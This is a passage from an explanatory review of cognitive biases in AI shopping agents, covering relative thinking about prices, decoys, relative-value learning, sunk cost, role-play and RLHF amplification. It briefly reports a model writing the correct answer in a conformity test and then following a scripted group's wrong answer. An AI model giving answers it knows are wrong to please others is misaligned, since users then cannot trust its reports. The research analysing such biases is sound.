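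Bini and colleagues' prompt made the question easier in two further ways. It contained both scenarios, so a model could repeat its first estimate, and it stated that the number was random. GPT-4o anchored on only 13% of questions when the number was plainly irrelevant, even though it was unlikely to know the answers. Comparing GPT-4's record with that 13%, rather than with the 37% for numbers that could have been hints, explains much of the puzzle.

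None of these explanations fits Llama 3 70B well. It was given the same prompt, its training data probably included descriptions of the same experiment, and it may well have been able to state the number of African countries, yet its answers followed the anchor every time. None of these studies varies knowledge, wording and prompt format separately. Choosing between the explanations would require doing that with more than one question.

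For an agent that spends money, the comparison questions are probably the better guide. An agent pricing a second-hand sofa can't recall the answer from memory, and the number it sees comes from a seller, who has an incentive to make it look plausible.

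## Relative thinking about prices and savings

Relative thinking can cost the user money even when the agent knows every price exactly, because the agent gives a saving the wrong weight. This differs from anchoring, which distorts the agent's estimate of what something is worth.

### The jacket and the calculator

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15. The salesman mentions that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, has the same calculator on sale for $10. 68% of people said they would make the trip, according to *相対思考の研究*, a review of the field by Yakushiji (藥師寺, 2026). A second group read the same story with the prices swapped, so that the calculator cost $125, or $120 at the other branch. Only 29% of them said they would go.

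Both groups planned to buy both items and could pay $140 in total now or $135 after a 20-minute drive. A person should make the drive only if avoiding it is worth less than $5 to them, so their answer should be the same in both versions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 39% of people would drive to save $5 on the cheap calculator but not on the expensive one.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found the same pattern when they put a version with a $10 saving to 2,058 Americans, each of whom saw either the cheap item or the expensive one. 74% said they would drive to save on the cheap item, compared with 34% for the expensive one. The effect appeared again when the same people answered about three weeks later. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, list a smaller effect from Many Labs 2, a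 large project that repeated classic psychology experiments. In that project, the odds of travelling were about twice as high when the discount was on the cheap item, compared with about five times as high in the original study.

### When a percentage is useful evidence

The best defence of the people who drove only for the cheap calculator is that a percentage can be evidence about other prices. A shop that charges $15 for something available elsewhere for $10 may be expensive across the board. If a customer expects to spend $600 there in the next year, and the same percentage gap applies to everything, moving to the cheaper shop would save $200. If the prices were $125 and $120, moving would save only $24. A large mark-up may also be a sign of unfair pricing, which some people legitimately prefer not to reward.

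This defence doesn't fit the original question very well. Both shops belong to the same chain and the lower price is a sale, so neither price is very useful for predicting what the branches will charge next month. The shopper also hears about the lower price before deciding whether to drive, so she has that information even if she doesn't go.

An agent that compares independent sellers has more reason to treat a percentage as evidence, but it should still convert that evidence into dollars. It can add the savings it expects on later purchases to the saving on this one, then compare the total with the cost of switching. A third off a $15 calculator that the user buys once saves $5, while 4% off a $150 weekly grocery bill saves $6 every week.

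### Weight that depends on the range

Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, give the error a precise form. In their model, a buyer compares options on several dimensions, such as quality, money and effort. The further apart the options are on a dimension, the less a fixed difference on that dimension counts:

$$U^N(c \mid C) = \sum_k w(\Delta_k)\, u_k(c_k), \qquad \Delta_k = \max_{c \in C} u_k(c_k) - \min_{c \in C} u_k(c_k)$$

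Here $C$ is the set of options, $c$ is one of them, and $u_k(c_k)$ is its true value on dimension $k$. The range $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the best and worst options on that dimension, and the weight $w$ falls as the range grows. A rational buyer would give every dimension the same weight and add up the true values.

The model also requires $w(\Delta)\,\Delta$ to rise with $\Delta$. A difference that fills the whole range therefore counts for more when the range is wider. For example, a $600 gap in a $600 range counts for more than a $50 gap in a $50 range.

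Bushong and colleagues suggest one possible weight:

$$w(\Delta) = (1-\rho) + \frac{\rho}{\Delta + \xi}$$

With $\rho = 0$ there is no relative thinking. Suppose, for example, that $\rho = 0.9$, $\xi = 10$, and the drive is as bad for the shopper as losing $4. She should drive to save $5, whatever the calculator's price. She has three options: buy nothing, buy here, or drive and buy there. Since buying nothing costs $0, the range on the money dimension is the calculator's full price, and the range on the effort dimension is 4.

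| Calculator's price | Weight on money | Weighted value of the $5 saving | Weighted cost of the drive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.136 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Drive |
| $125 | 0.107 | 0.53 | 0.66 | Stay |

The result holds only if the shopper regards buying nothing as an option, since otherwise the range of prices would be $5 in both versions. She must also think about the calculator separately from the jacket, because the range for the two together would be $140 in both.

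An older explanation is that people weigh a saving against the base price. Prospect theory's value function has this effect because it flattens as amounts grow. If the shopper measures prices from zero and the function's exponent is 0.88, the drop from $15 to $10 is worth about 3.3 units and the drop from $125 to $120 about 2.5, before any adjustment for loss aversion.

The economist Ofer Azar applied the same idea to how much more people will pay for a better product. Yakushiji gives this amount as $kP^{\alpha\beta}$, where $P$ is the price of the cheaper product, $k$ is the difference in value between the two products, $\alpha$ is the person's tendency to think relatively, and $\beta$ is how strongly the situation encourages such thinking. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1.

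Suppose someone would pay $20 on top of a $100 fare to leave at 7 a.m. instead of 4 a.m. The extra sleep is worth the same on a $400 flight, so the person should still be willing to pay only $20 more. If the premium instead grows with the fare raised to the power of 0.5, they would pay $40 more, and with an exponent of 1, they would pay $80 more. In *Relative Thinking in Consumer Choice Between Differentiated Goods and Services*, Azar reports this bias in four categories of goods and services. Sometimes only the relative price difference affected people's choices, and sometimes the absolute difference mattered too.

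The range and base-price explanations both fit the calculator problem, but they make different predictions when the range changes and the price doesn't. Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine shopping for a phone. One group expected to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend 5 to 55 minutes in the store. The other expected to pay between $190 and $810 and to spend 15 to 45 minutes. The researchers then told everyone that the phone cost exactly $500 and that they had been in the store for half an hour, and asked whether they would fill in a 15-minute survey to save $5.

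The first group was more willing, as the range model predicts. The saving was 1% of the price for both groups, so comparing the saving with the base price can't explain the difference. But the experiment changed the ranges of both times and prices, so it can't show how much each contributed.

If agents respond to ranges in the same way, the range of prices in search results could affect their choices even when the products they are seriously considering stay the same. Paying $50 more for a convenient flight would seem like a lot when fares range from $400 to $450, and much less when they range from $200 to $800. A seller could exploit this by listing a few very expensive products it doesn't expect to sell.

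Some sensitivity to the range may be reasonable, because a buyer who doesn't know how much a feature matters could guess from how widely products vary on it. Bushong and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the evidence, because range effects also appear when people choose between lotteries that differ only in their prizes and probabilities, where there is little to infer. An agent that compares dollar amounts has even less to infer, since the value of a dollar doesn't depend on the other prices in the list.

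Economists also disagree about the direction of the effect. In a rival theory by Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl, a dimension with a wider range attracts more attention and so gets more weight. Yakushiji considers this an open problem because nobody has established when each theory applies.

### The decoy effect

The range model also predicts the decoy effect, in which adding a third option shifts choices towards an option that is better than it. In an example from Bushong and colleagues, job X pays $100,000 with 199 days off, and job Y pays $110,000 with 189. For someone who values a day off at $1,000, the two are equally good. Job Z pays $120,000 but has only 119 days off, so for this person it is worse than either.

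Adding Z doubles the range of salaries, from $10,000 to $20,000, but increases the range of days off eightfold, from 10 to 80. Days off therefore lose more weight than salary does. Y's 10 fewer days off now seem smaller relative to its extra $10,000 in salary, so the person picks Y over X. In the best-known experiments, the decoy is worse in every respect than one of the original options, but not than the other.

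The decoy effect, unlike the calculator error, doesn't require anyone to misjudge a discount. Adding a third option changed the odds of choosing one portfolio over another in all twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested. That result alone doesn't show that the models weighed ranges as people do. Instruction tuning may also affect how strongly a model responds to a decoy.

### Real money

Most of the human evidence comes from questions about imaginary purchases. Yakushiji's survey separates these from experiments in which people's choices affected what they earned or paid, and the experiments' results are much less consistent.

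In a field experiment, Azar varied the prices of bagels and cream cheese and found no relative thinking. Yakushiji's 2025 experiment had people choose between shops with money at stake and also found none overall, although sensitivity may have varied with age. In contrast, Jason Somerville found in 2022 that people who had first seen a wider range of price differences were later less sensitive to them and chose expensive products more often. Bushong and colleagues found range effects when people chose between combinations of paid work and money, but a later extension of that design found only weak effects, which reversed when the task was complex.

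The size of the saving may matter too. In a 1999 study that Yakushiji describes, the percentage saved had a strong effect when savings were small, but people could give priority to the absolute amount when it was large enough.

These mixed results make it unclear how "human-like" a model is when it gives the usual human answer to the calculator question. That answer matches what people say they would do in an imaginary shop, but they may act differently with their own money. Similarly, an agent's answer to a survey question may not predict what it does at a checkout.

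### What language models answer

An early GPT model showed no relative thinking on this problem. Park and colleagues collected about 1,000 responses from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 1, which allows for varied answers. The model always, or nearly always, chose to travel, whether the discount was on the cheap item or the expensive one.

The model's consistency here isn't strong evidence of good judgement. It also gave nearly uniform answers in five other studies, including ones about moral dilemmas, where people disagree. Reversing the order of the answer options changed some of its uniform answers.

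The large models that Bini and colleagues tested responded more like people. The researchers call the question a test of "narrow framing", because a person who makes the error considers one purchase separately from the rest of the budget. They kept the prices but shortened the drive from 20 minutes to 5, to allow for inflation since 1981. They counted a response as human-like if the model chose to drive for the $15 calculator but not for the $125 one.

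GPT-4 gave this response 81% of the time and a rational one 19% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave it every time. The prompt again included both versions, showing that the saving and the drive were the same, which makes the inconsistency harder to justify. The problem is famous, so the models may also have been repeating its well-known answer.

Claude 3 Opus gave no rational and no human-like responses, but it is unclear how it answered the two yes-or-no questions. If Bini and colleagues counted any consistent pair of answers as rational, the model must have chosen to drive for the expensive calculator but not for the cheap one, which would be a strange reversal of the human pattern. If they counted only driving both times as rational, it could have refused both trips, which would be consistent for a user who dislikes driving. The second reading seems at least as likely, because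 their scheme was similarly strict about risk and classed a consistent gambler as "other".

In a somewhat newer study of a different task, Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini each participant's survey answers and told it to respond as that person would. Like the real participants, the simulated ones were more willing to drive to save money when the saving was a larger share of the price. But they didn't copy every human error. When asked how many African countries are in the UN, 98.8% of them gave the correct number and showed no anchoring. These results show that the model can reproduce relative thinking when asked to imitate someone, but they don't show that it would think this way when spending a user's money.

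The three studies are thin evidence about the agents that people use in late 2026. They cover models released between 2022 and early 2025, each uses essentially one question, and none tests that question on a reasoning model or in a real purchase. The reasoning models in *Sparks of Rationality* tended to maximise money by default, so they might handle the calculator problem better. But a model can do the arithmetic correctly when someone asks about a saving and still pass over savings that are a small percentage of the price when it searches a shop by itself. A shopping agent's general sensitivity to price is a separate question.

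A better test would have an agent buy products at many prices while the saving and the cost of switching stay fixed in dollars. If the agent switched less often as the price rose, and had no reason to expect further savings, it would be thinking relatively. Varying the other products in the search results would show whether the base price or the range of prices caused the effect.

### Learning from relative outcomes

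Language models also show a related bias, relative-value learning, when they learn from past results. They come to favour an option because it beat its earlier competitors, even if a new competitor pays more. This differs from the calculator problem, where the agent sees both prices and misjudges the difference between them.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, tested this with eight imaginary slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payouts in the pairs were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. A model made five choices within each pair and, after each choice, saw what both machines had paid. It then chose a machine from each of the 28 possible pairs, without feedback. The prompt always listed all past payouts, so the model could look back to find the better machine.

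GPT-4 Turbo learned the original pairs almost perfectly but often failed on new ones. When offered the $18 machine or the $21 machine, it chose the $21 machine in only 17% of runs. In the original pairs, the $18 machine had usually paid more than its partner, while the $21 machine had usually paid less. The model did better when the gap was larger, choosing the $33 machine over the $18 one in 90% of runs.

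The wording of the record strongly affected the models' choices. When each entry also stated how much more or less one machine had paid than the other, GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in only 3% of runs, and Llama 2 70B chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30. Asking the models to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing removed the bias, and GPT-4 Turbo then chose the $21 machine in 97% of runs. Asking them to rate their feelings about the machines had little effect.

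Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) then tested four models on five such tasks in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*. Adding explicit comparisons to the prompt raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.5% on the original sets of machines, but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% on the full range of combinations. With comparisons, the models favoured previous winners more than a perfect decision-maker would in four of the five tasks, compared with two when they saw a neutral record.

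To describe the mechanism, the researchers fitted the choices to a simple learning model, in which the value of a payout is

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x^{\text{ABS}} + \omega\, x^{\text{REL}}$$

The first term scales the payout to the range of all payouts seen so far. The second term uses only the payouts from the same round, so with two machines it is 1 for the better payout and 0 for the worse one, however small the gap. The weight $\omega$ on this relative term averaged 0.13 with the neutral record and 0.26 with explicit comparisons.

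A model can show this bias without tuning. Gemma 7B, a base model, chose the machines that had done better in their original pairs 91% of the time when the record included comparisons. A perfect decision-maker would have chosen them 62.5% of the time. With the neutral record, Gemma 7B chose them 61% of the time, so by this measure it showed a bias only when the prompt included the comparisons.

An agent that keeps notes on sellers could have the same problem. Suppose its notes say that seller A was $4 cheaper than B, and that seller C was $3 more expensive than D. If A and C later offer the same product, the agent may favour A because A was cheaper than the seller it was compared with, even though C's prices could be lower than A's. Recording each seller's full price would help, as would asking the agent to estimate the total cost before each choice. These results come from models from 2023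 and 2024 that had to answer without explaining their reasoning, so the size of the bias in current agents is unknown.

### What a 10% rule costs

An agent could show relative thinking by following a simple rule, such as switching sellers only for a discount of at least 10%. Suppose that each switch costs the user $2, perhaps in extra delivery charges, and that the products and sellers are otherwise equivalent. The user needs ten items at $20 and ten at $400. Another seller offers $3 off each $20 item and $15 off each $400 item.

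| Order | Discount | Agent's decision | Net saving available | Net saving obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items at $20, each $3 cheaper elsewhere | 15% | Switch | $30 − $20 = $10 | $10 |
| Ten items at $400, each $15 cheaper elsewhere | 3.75% | Stay | $150 − $20 = $130 | $0 |

The user would be $140 better off with an agent that switched whenever the saving exceeded $2, but only $10 better off with one that followed the 10% rule.

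The rule is exactly right only for a $20 item, where 10% of the price equals the $2 cost of switching. Below that price, the agent sometimes switches at a loss, though the loss is always less than $2. Above it, the net saving the agent can pass up grows with the price, reaching almost $38 on a $400 item.

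## Whether a human-like choice comes from a human-like process

A model that makes a human-like error on a famous problem may or may not make the same error when it shops, depending on what caused the first error.

Suppose a user asks her agent to buy a chef's knife and mentions that she has just finished a demanding project. The agent picks a $70 knife, though it would have picked a $30 one if she had described the knife as an ordinary purchase. People also tend to spend more when they see a purchase as a treat, so the agent's behaviour is human-like, but at least four processes could explain it.

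| Process | Why the agent picks the $70 knife | What should happen with a new kind of purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The request resembles a published experiment, and the model repeats the usual result. | The effect fades if the product and wording resemble no published experiment. |
| Role-play | The model plays a typical shopper, who would treat herself. | The effect persists, but changes if the prompt gives the model another character, such as a purchasing officer. |
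| Guessing | The model infers that this user wants a nicer knife. | The effect persists if the remark is evidence of what the user wants, but disappears if she gives an exact rule for choosing. |
| Biased weighing | The remark changes how the model weighs the two knives, although it gives no reason to. | The effect persists in all these cases, even when the user has given an exact rule. |

These processes can occur together. For example, a model that knows little about its user might guess that she is like most people, in which case guessing and role-play lead to the same choice. Recall alone would harm users the least, since few real purchases resemble a psychology experiment.

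### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how much recall matters by varying how closely prompts resembled published experiments. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented it as a routine task. The content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, such as a logistics failure in place of the disease outbreak. Some prompts also included a sentence describing the model as either agreeable or sceptical and independent. Bose ran each combination with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items.

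The conformity experiment used three models. The other experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table gives that model's results without a character description.

| Effect | People | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of wrong answers that follow the group) | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
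| Framing (extra choices of the certain option with gain wording) | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost (extra choices to continue a project) | 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the conformity task, the model matched line lengths after five scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B sometimes wrote down the correct line and then followed the group, so it evidently hadn't misjudged the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed without a character description. When the prompt described an agreeable character and named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of textbook trials but only 4% of invented ones, as we would expect if it were recalling the textbook version. For gpt-oss-120B, switching from textbook to invented trials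 lowered conformity only from 97% to 86%, so memorised details explain little of its behaviour.

Framing also depended on the name, but the effect was larger in the invented scenario. If the model were repeating memorised answers, the effect should be smaller there. The model could still have learned that people in framing experiments reverse their choices, and applied that to a new story. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 points may not mean much. It is also unclear how many models need the name to show a framing effect, since Chandramouli and Gernand found large framing gaps in all six models they tested.

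The sceptical description reversed the framing effect in the named versions, to −32 points in the textbook scenario and −46 points in the invented one. Role-play could explain this, but the model could also have treated the description's phrase "comfortable disagreeing with others" as an instruction to disagree.

Anchoring didn't depend on the name. The anchor had no effect when the model could answer correctly without it, but the model's answer nearly matched the anchor when the quantity was invented. As Bose points out, the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may have been rational. A better test of bias would use quantities that the model can estimate only roughly without an anchor.

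### Why sunk cost never appeared

A sunk cost is unrecoverable money already spent. It should not affect whether to continue a project, but it makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. In Bose's twelve combinations of name, content and character, the effect was exactly zero in nine and less than 2 points in the other three.

Bose suggests that pride and anticipated regret, which may drive the human error, might have no equivalent in such a test, though the experiment can't show this. A simpler possible explanation is that the model followed the advice in the prompts, which stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. It would then abandon the project whether or not the prompt mentioned past spending, and the measured effect would be zero.

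Another model resisted the sunk-cost bias without being told the answer, but only in some roles. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini played a financial executive. After it had put $10 million into a division that then did badly, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million, and slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the first investment. People in the original experiment invested most when the failed decision was their own. As an adviser, o4-mini never supported an executive's plan to reinvest after bad results.

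The researchers then gave o4-mini a much more elaborate character, a vice president who had championed one division for over two decades. His stock options depended on the division, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college tuition to pay. The model now gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% of it in 97% of runs.

This looks like role-play, but it isn't clearly a sunk-cost error, because a man whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it. Barkett and colleagues also had no comparison group that saw the same business situation without the personal history. They report that two models deliberating as equals reinvested in 99.2% of runs, but their paper gives contradictory average allocations for those runs.

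### Role-play and imitation

A model may be role-playing even when no one has assigned it a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. As evidence, they note that Anthropic's model Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. They also cite experiments on an internal feature that is active when the model reads text involving sarcastic people. When researchers strengthened this feature, the assistant became sarcastic.

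If Marks and colleagues are right, a shopping agent could carry over the habits of the human characters its own character derives from. They are unsure how complete this account is. It is also hard to test on economic biases. A helpful character could plausibly be a careful shopper or an impulsive one, so the account predicts a particular bias only if someone first specifies which.

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested the narrower idea that models copy whatever they are told people did. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In one version, they also told the model that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a guaranteed amount in one currency and a lottery paying either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Each model completed 100 separate runs of each version.

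When the certain amount was 10, copying people cost nothing, and 37.5% of runs took that amount only if it was in the currency people preferred. When it was 5, copying people cost half the money, but 17% of runs still copied them.

In a second experiment, the prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence that they like Tenits, because 12 is more money than 11. In the same way, customers who choose one coffee brand's 500 g bag over a rival's 450 g bag at the same price haven't shown that they prefer the brand. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o stated in every run that people preferred them. Its conclusion was mistaken but not entirely baseless, because the prompt also mentioned that people "tend to treat them differently".

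A third experiment described fictitious people who were either averse to losses or keen on gambles. Qwen's loss factor was 1.74 after the first description and about 0.93 after the second. GPT-4o's changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The number of people described, 10,583 or 43, made no significant difference. Recall of a particular experiment can't explain these results, because the currencies and the participants were invented. The models may have treated the reported choices as advice, but then they should have given more weight to the larger group.

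### Treats and staples

Similar choices can come from different processes. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options for 100 rounds and saw the results of both after each round. In one task, one option gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, while the other always gave zero. People chose the gamble, which lost points on average, 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time.

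The models usually chose whichever option had just paid more, while people's choices reflected more of the earlier results they had seen. After the gamble produced one of its rare large losses, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then mostly returned to it. An agent that picked sellers this way would avoid a seller for one order after a failed delivery, then go back.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for such differences in purchases. They started from a theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, in which a buyer first places a purchase in a category, such as treats or staples, by its similarity to past purchases. The category then determines how much attention price and quality get. The buyer's valuation of product $j$ is

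$$u_j = \alpha_Q q_j - \alpha_P p_j$$

where $q_j$ is its quality, $p_j$ its price, and $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ are the weights on them. Suppose a standard jar of jam costs $4 and has a quality score of 50, while a fancy one costs $9 and scores 70. The buyer picks the fancy jar if $20\,\alpha_Q > 5\,\alpha_P$, which means that she would pay more than 25 cents for each extra point of quality. Seeing jam as a treat should raise that amount.

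The team covered 100 kinds of products, each with five versions of rising price and quality, and paired neighbouring versions in both orders. This gave 800 choices between a standard and a premium product. Before each choice, the prompt gave a neutral request or added one of five pairs of cues:

| Cue | Treat version | Staple version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity or an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out item without overpaying |
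| Shop | A curated page with staff picks | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A gift card | A regular checking account |
| Justification | A reward after a demanding project | An ordinary, practical purchase |
| Focus | What the product would be like to use | How to complete the purchase, and concrete trade-offs |

The dataset had about 140,000 trials, including versions that changed only the premium product's price or description. The twelve models included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and several smaller Gemma and Qwen models.

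All twelve models picked the premium product more often with treat cues than with staple cues, and on average they were more than twice as likely to. The justification cue had the largest effect, raising the premium share by 248%, and the payment cue had the smallest, raising it by 36%. The models chose much the same with a neutral request as with treat cues, so most of the gap came from staple cues lowering the premium share.

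### A human-like choice with different weights

To see whether the weights had shifted too, Sun and colleagues varied the premium product's price and quality separately and fitted, in simplified form,

$$\ell = \beta_H H + \beta_R \log r + \beta_{HR}\, H \log r + \text{controls}$$

$\ell$ measures how strongly the model favours the premium product, and $H$ is 1 with a treat cue and 0 with a staple cue. In the price test, $r$ is the factor by which the price rose. In the quality test, $r$ is the ratio of the two quality scores. The coefficient $\beta_H$ is the fixed amount that the treat cue adds to $\ell$, and $\beta_{HR}$ shows whether the cue changes the model's sensitivity to price or quality. The theory predicts that a treat cue makes a buyer less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality.

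This part covered five cues and ten models, excluding GPT and Gemini because they didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Only 26% of the 50 model-cue pairs shifted in the predicted direction on both price and quality, while 12% shifted the opposite way on both and 62% matched the prediction on only one. If every shift had gone either way at random, 25% would have matched on both. Still, the models weren't choosing randomly, since they all favored lower prices and higher quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price cut its share by 15 percentage points on average.

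The 26% figure comes from a stricter test than the theory requires. Suppose a treat cue halved a model's sensitivity to price and cut its sensitivity to quality by a tenth. The model would then pay 80% more for each point of quality, as the theory predicts for treats, but the pair would fail the test because sensitivity to quality fell. The 62% of mixed cases could therefore include some human-like trade-offs. The study had no human participants answer the same questions, so it compares the models with a theory and earlier experiments.

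The theory did better on how buyers categorise purchases. The researchers showed models eight example problems with cues but no answers, then a different product without a cue. The models picked the premium product 74% of the time when all eight examples had treat cues and 49% when all had staple cues. Cues also had less effect on products that clearly belong to one category, such as dish soap or watercolour paints, than on products in between. They had more effect when the model had been unsure between the two products, though the researchers consider this a weaker test. The researchers also note that other theories could predict the same patterns.

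If the effect came from limited computing power, larger models and step-by-step reasoning should reduce it. The two largest Qwen 3 models reacted less to cues than the two smaller ones, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reacted about three times as strongly as the 4-billion-parameter one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted more than the largest Qwen 3 model. Switching on reasoning didn't reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen 3 models and significantly increased it in two.

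In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), by contrast, reasoning models were less sensitive than conversational ones to the order and framing of risky options, and came closer to maximising the expected payoff. The results may differ because an agent can calculate that two descriptions of a gamble have the same expected payoff, but it cannot calculate how much a better knife is worth to its user.

### When guessing is good service

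In the knife example, the agent may have done what the user wanted. Sun and colleagues wrote their cues in the shopper's own voice, and each prompt ended by asking which option "I" should choose. A shopper who calls a purchase "a reasonable treat" gives the agent some evidence that she would enjoy spending more, and one who wants to replace a worn-out knife "without overpaying" has practically stated a price preference. The researchers suggest that the most advanced models in their study may have reacted most strongly to the cues because they were guessing what the shopper wanted.

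The payment cue fits this explanation fairly well. It specified that the shopper would keep any unspent money, so the gift card gave little reason to spend more, and the cue had the smallest effect. But it still raised the premium share by 36%, which is harder to defend as good service.

A better test gives the agent an exact rule for choosing. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) told five open-weight models to choose the cheapest product that met every listed requirement and fitted the budget. Each of the 24 tasks had one right answer. The researchers then added reviews of packaging, appearance and other features that the rule didn't mention.

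Reviews more than doubled the probability that the models assigned to the wrong product. Praise for that product raised the probability by 19 percentage points, and criticism of it raised the probability by 17. The user's unstated wishes can't explain this, since she had already given the rule and would hardly want a product more because a reviewer disliked it. The increase was larger when the wrong product broke one of her requirements than when it merely cost more. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't run the product test on commercial models.

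Even when an agent should guess what a user wants, it can guess badly. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models had to infer users' preferences from hints in earlier conversations. Averaged across models, they were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype and 33.0% when it went against one. A user with unusual tastes may therefore get what a typical person would want. Accuracy was lower, at 17.5%, when the models had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, which matters for an agent that buys gifts.

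An agent could ask users about their preferences instead of inferring them, though one question may not be enough. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), a simulated clothes shopper told GPT-5.2 that she was flexible about sleeves and colour, and the model moved on to searching without exploring either. Some shoppers don't yet know what they want, so an agent may have to show them examples before they have any preference to infer.

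### Whether a different mechanism needs a different remedy

A remedy for human bias can work on an AI model even when nobody has shown that the model shares the human mechanism behind the bias. Psychologists sometimes reduce bias by asking people to consider a set of similar decisions together. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that when GPT-4o answered questions about six gambles together instead of one at a time, the reported behaviour of other people affected only its choice on the gamble with equal gains and losses, where copying them cost nothing on average.

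Some remedies can reduce a bias even when its cause is unknown. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that favour products from certain websites. Hiding the source, supplying missing information, and adding a prompt against preconceptions each weakened this preference, so the success of any one remedy is weak evidence of which process caused it.

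Knowing the cause still helps predict where a remedy will fail. If an agent has misjudged what a user wants, an exact rule from the user should fix the problem. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested already had an exact rule, so a more detailed one would probably help less than keeping irrelevant reviews out of the prompt. In the chef's knife example, telling the agent to consider only price and quality could remove a real bias, but it could also make the agent ignore the user's hint that she wanted something nicer.

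Fixes that change the model itself depend even more on the mechanism. Owusu and colleagues traced how an irrelevant number affects a model's answer. They kept some internal connections as they were in a run without the number and gave all the others their values from a run with it. Keeping the connections they ranked highest restored most of the model's original preference for the correct answer. But the most important connections differed between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so a fix designed for one might not work on the other.

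## Whether training on human feedback strengthens or weakens the biases

Owusu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen anchored more than the base model, while neither version of Llama anchored much. Tuning can therefore strengthen a bias, at least in some models. RLHF seems an even more likely source of human errors because it trains the model directly on human judgements.

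### The case against human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and developers use these picks to train a reward model that scores answers. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If raters judge with human biases, biased answers will get higher scores and the language model will learn to give them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* and warn that the tuned model may amplify the biases.

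The reward model usually assumes that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even split.

Suppose a user asks whether to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, and raters choose between the answers "make the trip" and "stay". If 70% of them prefer the trip, a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two answers reproduces their split.

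In the second step, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the scores are unreliable for answers unlike those the raters saw. The tuned model that makes the best trade-off between score and penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability of an answer before this training, $\pi$ is the probability afterwards, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

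| Penalty weight | "Make the trip", starting from 50% | "Make the trip", starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 78% |
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 99% |

If the model starts with an even split, a weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split and a smaller weight exaggerates it. The last column shows a model that had already learned the human split from its training text. Even with a weight of 1, that model ends up at 84%, because the human tendency counts twice, once from the text and once from the raters.

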